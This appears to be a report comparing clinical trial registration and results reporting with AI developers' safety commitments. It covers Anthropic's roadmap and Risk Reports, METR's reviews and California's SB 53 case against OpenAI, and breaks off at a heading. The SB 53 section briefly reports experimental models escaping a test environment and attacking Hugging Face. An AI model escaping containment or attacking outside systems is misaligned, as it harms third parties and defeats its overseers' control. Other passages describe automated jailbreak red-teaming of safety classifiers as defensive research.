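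The law leaves out early safety trials and studies that only observe patients, among others. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that the law covers fewer than 15% of registered studies that began between 2017 and 2023.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor for submitting nothing or submitting false information. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine in 2025 at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, can also withhold grants.

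### COMPare: checking 67 trials by hand

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they listed the outcomes planned before the trial began and looked for them in the article. They took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial if they could find one, and from the registry and its archive for the other 38 trials.

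All five journals appeared on the list of those endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines that allows researchers to change outcomes as long as they say so and give reasons. The team therefore counted openly declared changes as correct reporting. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy:

- Of 97 planned primary outcomes, the articles correctly reported 76%.
- Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, they reported 55%.
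- They added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

One of the 67 was a trial of a 12-week treatment for hepatitis C, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The team's records show how planned and published outcomes can drift apart:

| Planned outcome | In the article |
|---|---|
| Patients who stopped treatment because of adverse events (primary) | Reported as a secondary outcome |
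| Virus undetectable 4 weeks after treatment ended | Missing |
| Virus undetectable during treatment, up to week 8 | Reported for weeks 2 and 4 only |
| Change in virus level since the start | Missing |

NEJM told journalists that the second outcome was in the article, but the figure the journal cited was for the fourth week of treatment rather than the fourth week after treatment ended.

The comparison took between one and seven hours per trial, even though the registered outcomes were in named fields. The fields separate the outcome from its time frame, but researchers fill them with free text and may word the outcome differently in the article. The team twice marked an outcome as missing when the article had reported it in different terms. No one showed the team any other errors among the 756 discrepancies. An identifier for each outcome, repeated in the article, would have saved much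 of this work.

Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies affected the trials' conclusions, so the 87% does not show that most of these trials misled doctors about a treatment. Some discrepancies clearly mattered little. In the hepatitis trial, only one of the 624 patients on the drugs stopped because of an adverse event, and readers could still find that figure. But switching outcomes can be harmful. Eight earlier studies had examined its effect on statistical significance and found that it favoured significant results in half of the trials.

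### How the journals answered

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
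| NEJM | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The percentages for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are based on only nine and four outcomes, respectively. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter, and its editors never said whether they agreed with the criticism.

*NEJM* said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any reader could compare the article with the registry. Both *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every outcome, which is hard to accept because the articles included hundreds of outcomes that no one had planned. *JAMA* also complained that the letters were repetitive and short on detail. The team rewrote its later letters in response, but *JAMA* published none of them either.

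The editors of *Annals* made the more serious argument that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change. The editors also called registry entries vague and out of date, and said they relied on protocols instead. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders could not repeat the editors' check. One article listed its protocol as available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the article's statement and, from April 2016, required authors to submit protocols for publication, a change the journal said it had planned before the dispute.

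### Late, vague and conflicting entries

The editors were right that some registry entries are poor. If Rowan registered only "blood pressure", with no time frame, almost any blood pressure result would match. For one *Annals* trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A researcher could then report whichever set best fit the results.

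Some researchers also register trials late, when they may already have seen some of the data. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Software can easily detect late registration by comparing the registration date with the start date, as long as the recorded start date is accurate.

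*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left completed trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. US job-training centres shifted dates in a similar way when they delayed closing cases.

### Did registration change what trials found?

If researchers used to pick the outcomes that came out well, registration should have made positive results rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Researchers had registered none of the trials published before 2000, but had registered all of the later ones before publication.

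| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to call that outcome primary, the success rate could have been close to that of the earlier trials.

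Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments rather than placebos, which would make a benefit harder to show, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. They say their study can't show that registration caused the fall.

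Eighteen of the 25 later trials listed in the paper first received funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Registration could have stopped the researchers running them from switching outcomes at the end, but it came too late to influence their original choice of outcomes. The fall from 57% to 8% is therefore suggestive evidence that public commitments limit selective reporting, but it probably overstates the effect of registration.

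### The automated list of overdue results

Checking whether results are late is much easier than comparing outcomes, because the relevant dates have precise definitions. The Bennett Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, has run a public website since 2018 that does this automatically. Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains the method:

1. The software downloads the registry's data and works out which trials the law covers.
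2. It adds a year to each trial's primary completion date, plus 30 days for delays in posting. If the sponsor has certified a delay, it allows two further years.
3. If the sponsor has still submitted no results, the site lists the trial as overdue, names the sponsor and calculates the largest fine that FDA could impose.

If Rowan submitted nothing, its trial would appear on the list at the end of March 2026, even if Rowan had marked it "ongoing", because the software ignores that field. If Rowan never entered an actual completion date, the software would use the anticipated one, as the law does. Rowan could keep moving the anticipated date, as an AI developer can with a target date, but the archive would record each change.

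*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, used the same method on all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials and at any time for 64%. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst rate, at 31%.

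Later figures suggest only modest progress. *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cites estimates from January 2021 that more than 30% of trials had no results. The newest official figure is 29.6% (FDA, 2026). The methods differ, so small changes between these figures mean little, but almost a third of the trials still lacked results eight years after the first results under the 2017 rules were due.

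Publicity may have improved reporting slightly. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, used the Oxford data to press 39 sponsors to report. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that these sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. UAEM did not compare them with sponsors it had not pressed, so some or all of the rise might have happened anyway.

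### Why detection did not bring compliance

FDA must take several steps before it can fine anyone. It first sends a Pre-Notice, a letter warning that results seem to be missing and that the agency will check again after 30 days. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, FDA can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to act.

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that FDA sent 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists eight formal Notices since 2021 and, as of July 2026, no fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

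In a letter, FDA (2024) rejected calls for tougher enforcement, saying that it has limited staff and prefers to spend their time where the benefit to public health is greatest. It also said that it must prove a violation to impose a fine, and that the sponsor can ask for a hearing and then appeal twice. Finally, it said that no algorithm can reliably identify the trials the law covers, so its staff have to check confidential documents by hand.

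The registry's design partly explains that last point. The registry records which trials are covered but does not publish this, and it keeps some of the relevant fields confidential. DeVito and colleagues left out any trial whose coverage depended on a confidential field. Their list is good enough to show whom to ask, even if FDA needs more evidence to punish anyone. FDA took a similar approach on 30 March 2026, when it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials.

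Sponsors seem to report missing results when FDA asks for them. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all the Pre-Notices that FDA had sent up to April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. More than 90% of the recipients had since reported, typically within about three weeks. FDA chose whom to write to, so other sponsors might respond less readily, and the threat of a fine may partly explain why the letters worked. But the main problem appears to have been that FDA sent so few, just 57 in eight years, when almost 3,000 trials had no results. In 2024 it refused to commit to sending 250 a year.

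The effect of a reminder also depends on why sponsors fail to report. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, say that most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The 2019 data mostly support Wicks and Clissold. Companies have more to lose from bad results, yet their odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with many trials also did far better than those with few, which fits the idea that reporting depends on having staff who know how to do it. However, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave overdue trials unreported, so some may well have been hiding results.

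Medical journals had earlier enforced registration without fines. In 2005 a group of leading journals began refusing to consider unregistered trials, and Goldacre and colleagues credit this with driving the growth of registration. The journals had this power because researchers needed to publish in these journals, which could do without any one trial. They could have used the same power against outcome switching by making authors list every planned outcome and explain each change before publication, but COMPare found that they often did not. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can refuse one that leaves out a promised test. A government or large customer would have to require the results of promised tests before allowing or buying a model.

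## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap: dated goals and published updates

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a list of goals for its own safety work, with target dates, and a log of the outcome of each. The list is written as prose on a web page. Anthropic sets the goals, does the work and grades the results itself.

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals, with version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That version also added Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months.

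### What version 3 replaced

Earlier versions of the policy relied on if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards. It promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, the old policy might have required safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had described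 security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay its most capable models if necessary when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures.

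The roadmap goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will grade its progress on them openly, and hopes public deadlines will push its departments to work together. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was unimpressed, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

That is mostly fair, because a company that misses one of these goals has not broken a promise. But the old promises were less binding than they sounded. Anthropic could rewrite them, as it did, and it had left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined, so no one could have checked whether those safeguards were in place. The new goals are easier to check, but they cover much less than a promise not to deploy an unsafe model.

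The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months. Because the interval was exact, even a trivial delay was visible, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

### The log as a performance report

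Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The roadmap has its own log, with twelve entries up to 19 October. *Previous goals* archives the original wording, target date and status of each goal that Anthropic has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Target | Reported by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April |
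| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled as of 8 July |
| Keep models in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Outperform human jailbreakers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
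| Keep central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The log doesn't show whether Anthropic met the deadline for two of these goals. Anthropic reported the security projects a day after their target date and the policy proposals a week after theirs, without saying when it had finished either. Separate fields for the completion date and the reporting date would make this clear.

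The archive also records how confident Anthropic said it was of reaching several of the goals. Most performance reports lack this information, which helps readers spot easy targets. Anthropic was "highly confident" about both April goals but only moderately confident about outperforming human jailbreakers.

Some goals are almost impossible to fail. In October, Anthropic promised that by 15 January 2027 it would either publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to. Anyone will be able to check whether it has done so, but meeting such an easy goal will show little.

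### Research security: a delay, a misprint and "broadly achieved"

In April, Anthropic set separate goals for its two security projects. The first goal was to build a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. Phase 1, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the components needed and a first analysis of costs and timelines. The second goal, due on 30 September, was to build a prototype that could prove which set of *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, had produced a given output. The proof would fail if attackers had secretly altered the model.

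On 5 May, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed Phase 1 to 30 September. It said it wanted to put the resources into broad security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

The roadmap then gave the wrong date for the first target. A June copy of the page, which lists Anthropic's goals as of 5 May, gives it as 15 September. Anthropic corrected the date on 29 July and recorded the correction in the log. The archive shows only the correct date, so anyone comparing it with a saved copy of the roadmap might suspect that Anthropic had quietly moved a deadline. Taking the date in both places from a single record would have prevented the mismatch.

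Anthropic reported the results on 19 October:

| Planned | Reported |
|---|---|
| Inventory of needed components | Inventory of needed security controls |
| First analysis of costs and timelines | Tests of the cost in productivity; no timelines mentioned |
| Mock-up with isolated networks | Prototypes running real workloads |
| Matching physical security | Not a focus, because other work came first |
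| Prototype to prove which weights produced an output | Prototype running on live systems |

Phase 1 required only the first two items, so Anthropic did more than required in some ways and possibly less in others. In the log, Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first project. In the archive, the status of both projects is "Completed September 30, 2026", so software that read only the status field would miss the qualification in the log.

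Anthropic also renamed the second project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks the old name suggested a narrower method than the project needs. Outsiders can compare the two descriptions, but they would need to examine the prototype to know whether it proves as much as the original goal implied.

The delay looks more like Anthropic learning from experience than gaming its deadline, because it announced the delay before the deadline, explained it and kept the goal. But Anthropic moved the resources to broad security improvements, the goal whose progress outsiders are least able to check, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worthwhile.

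### Red-teaming: a stated test and a numerical result

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for finding *jailbreaks*, or ways around these protections.

In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

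The company built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounty against three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic says it completed the work on 6 October, almost three months early.

This goal is the closest to a registered clinical trial, because Anthropic published the test before it had the result. As in many trials, the reported result doesn't quite match the plan. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic also compared its system with the best human entry on each question, which it had not said in February that it would do. That seems a reasonable way to represent the whole group, but it ignores the possibility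 that many people with different, weaker jailbreaks would together reveal more than a single excellent attack would.

The 24 comparisons also reuse the same eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate questions would. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic scored the entries, how many attempts its system made or whether staff developed the system on those same questions. Anthropic plans to publish more detail, which could answer some of this.

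Anthropic shows little sign of having gamed this goal. The margin is wide, the goal was not obviously easy, and the comparison was close to the one Anthropic had promised. Anyone can check that the reported result passes the stated test, but confirming the result would require access to the classifiers and the winning entries.

### Alignment: a goal retired after its deadline

Claude's constitution is a document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The alignment goal, due on 1 October, was a set of measures for keeping the models in line with it. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after that date:

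| Part of the goal | Anthropic's account | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done | The public text, but not the one used in training |
| Assess models' behaviour and publish findings | Done for all assessed models | The system cards |
| Use evidence from inside the models | Done in all recent system cards | The system cards |
| Test its own arguments thoroughly | Done less extensively than intended | The exercises described in Risk Reports |
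| Check a sample of training data | Done at first, then stopped as a routine | Whether Risk Reports describe the process, but not the data |

Anthropic had already changed the first part in July. It originally required Anthropic to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Now the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 January and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but it can give the company several more months. There is a sensible case for the change, since a revised text doesn't affect anyone until a model trained on it is deployed.

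Anthropic stopped the routine check of training data because it had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A later check also flagged nothing. Stopping may have been a sensible response to these results, since a redundant check is not worth running. But the check may instead have found nothing new because it is bad at finding problems. Anthropic could test this by planting examples that clearly violate the constitution and seeing whether the check flags them. It does not say whether it tried this.

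Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. It was much more open than the US State Department was when its performance goals disappeared, because Anthropic listed what it had done and admitted falling short on one part. But it never said whether it had met the goal as a whole, even though open grading was supposed to make up for the lack of hard commitments.

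The roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. In the section on future models, Anthropic still expects to have accomplished most of "the goals listed above", including systematic alignment audits, although the roadmap no longer lists that goal. If each goal had an identifier, software could flag the broken reference.

### Security: a strong majority of a list

The goal that gained resources in May is to achieve "a strong majority" of the security improvements on Anthropic's list by 1 July 2027. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic does not name the improvements, give their number or specify what share would be a strong majority.

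Anthropic has a good reason to keep at least some of the list private, since it could show attackers where the company is weak. It redacts parts of the public roadmap for the same reason, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. They can check whether Anthropic meets the goal, but outsiders without the list would have to take its word for the result.

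A strong majority is also an odd measure because Anthropic says in the same summary that security depends on the weakest link. If its list had 40 improvements, Anthropic could complete the easiest 30 and leave open the one gap that an attacker would use.

In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platform, explaining that both matter more as it builds its own data centres. That seems like an ordinary response to a changing business, but adding items can also raise the reported completion rate without any progress on the original list. If Anthropic had completed 24 of 40 improvements (60%) and then added ten that were nearly finished, it could soon report 34 of 50 (68%). Outsiders couldn't tell if this had happened, though nothing suggests that it did.

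Anthropic could make the goal easier to check without revealing the list. It could publish the number of items, the share it needs to complete and a hash of the full list, as Zhu did with framework files. An auditor with access could later confirm that the list still matches the hash and count the finished items.

### Risk Reports: what Anthropic discloses and who reviews it

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February and its second on 14 August, within the promised six months. The policy requires each report to cover any changes to the roadmap and any missed goals, along with Anthropic's evidence about models' capabilities, its safeguards and its overall judgement of risk.

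The August report runs to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post by a security specialist, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, assuming that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

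A reviewer needs access to test that assumption. Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if a report covers models above Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions are so extensive that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's trust can also request a review. The company is also to hire a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That assessment doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions about risk were right, so it is closer to a format check than to substantive verification.

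Anthropic has also invited reviews that the policy did not require. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. By the autumn, METR was measuring that speed-up from inside the company.

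### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

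METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. The index was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

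Internal data mattered to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Even a complete public database of system cards would not have included those scores.

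METR also reviewed the August Risk Report's claims about automated research, in both its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

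The public statement was true of Anthropic's central estimate, 1.97, and software would accept it because that is less than 2. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure Anthropic was about it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A structured record with required fields for the estimate and its range would have made this kind of rounding harder, provided Anthropic was willing to publish the numbers.

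Such a record would also have to state which measure it uses. The August statement compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline estimate compares recent progress with earlier progress. The two can differ if, for example, AI doubles the speed of research but new ideas become twice as hard to find, so that progress is no faster than before. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research partly to deal with this case, which it decided would not count as crossing the threshold.

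In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR disagreed about the early warning, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted and why

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration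 is likely to continue.

The stated reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up theirs, which would worsen the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic would also want to keep those details secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let some independent readers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

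Even full access to the redacted evidence would not settle every question. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is much better than silent omissions. Since July, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. The policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons. If Anthropic tagged each redaction with one of these, software could count how often it gave each reason, but a reviewer would still need to see the hidden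 text to judge whether the reason was good.

The terms of an outside review matter as much as the access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under weaker terms than their colleagues had in November. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned of the review.

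## OpenAI's missing risk tiers and the California law that binds companies to their frameworks

Anthropic calls its roadmap goals non-binding, so it can miss one without breaking a promise. But since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing three models without the risk ratings described in its framework.

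### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

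The law deals with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It counts three kinds of incident:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
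- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

The main duties are:

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | By the time of deployment | The public |
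| Summarise risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months by default | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics, such as setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. Its transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results. The developer can put this information in a system card instead of a separate document.

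Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe it is, and no one else can sue for this penalty. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework. A company can defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence does not cover failing to follow the framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, so the publicity from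 a lawsuit may worry companies more than the fine.

### No required data format

SB 53 does not prescribe a data format. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the duties that follow only require companies to publish documents "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, so a PDF is enough.

The legislature listed some of what the reports must contain. A transparency report must include seven basic items, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These lists would be easy to turn into a schema, but the items that matter most for safety are the least defined. The legislature asked for "summaries" of risk assessments without saying what a summary must contain.

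### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws built on California's approach. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would draw on all three, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If Congress adopted the proposal without changing how the laws work, California's loose reporting rules could apply nationwide.

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but can limit what they publish to summaries. OpenAI, for example, describes its public *Frontier Governance Framework* as a summary of its EU framework. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is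 due within a month.

A shared schema could serve both the public and the regulator if it marked which fields go only to the regulator. Outsiders would then know that an answer missing from the public version exists, though they still couldn't read it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023. The framework rates dangerous capabilities against two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks.

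OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so breaching only the Preparedness Framework might not violate the law's requirement that a company follow its framework. A false statement about the Preparedness Framework could still be illegal.

The new framework has four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines *risk tiers* from 1 to 3 for three of them. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model might help with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

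To decide whether a model has reached a new tier, OpenAI first runs tests with pass marks that it set in advance. A low score can rule out a new tier, but a high score does not prove the model has reached one. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

### What the Midas Project alleged

The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards gave risk tiers. The group was especially concerned about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment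 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it had complied. It said it shares its findings in system cards and frameworks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit legal requirements.

The system cards do include ratings under the Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats the models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and says that none of them reach High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had given the same ratings in the preview card. Readers can use these ratings to guess some of the missing tiers:

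| Category | Tiers defined | GPT-5.6's published rating | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 to 3 | High | 2 |
| Weapons | 1 to 3 | High, for biological and chemical risk | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly exploratory | Below High, for self-improvement only | Unclear |

The guess for weapons is fairly safe, because both High and Tier 2 concern how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and describes its abilities in almost the same terms as Tier 3. Leaving out these tiers therefore hid little information. The missing tier for loss of control is more serious, because no published rating can be used in its place.

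### Did OpenAI have to publish the tiers?

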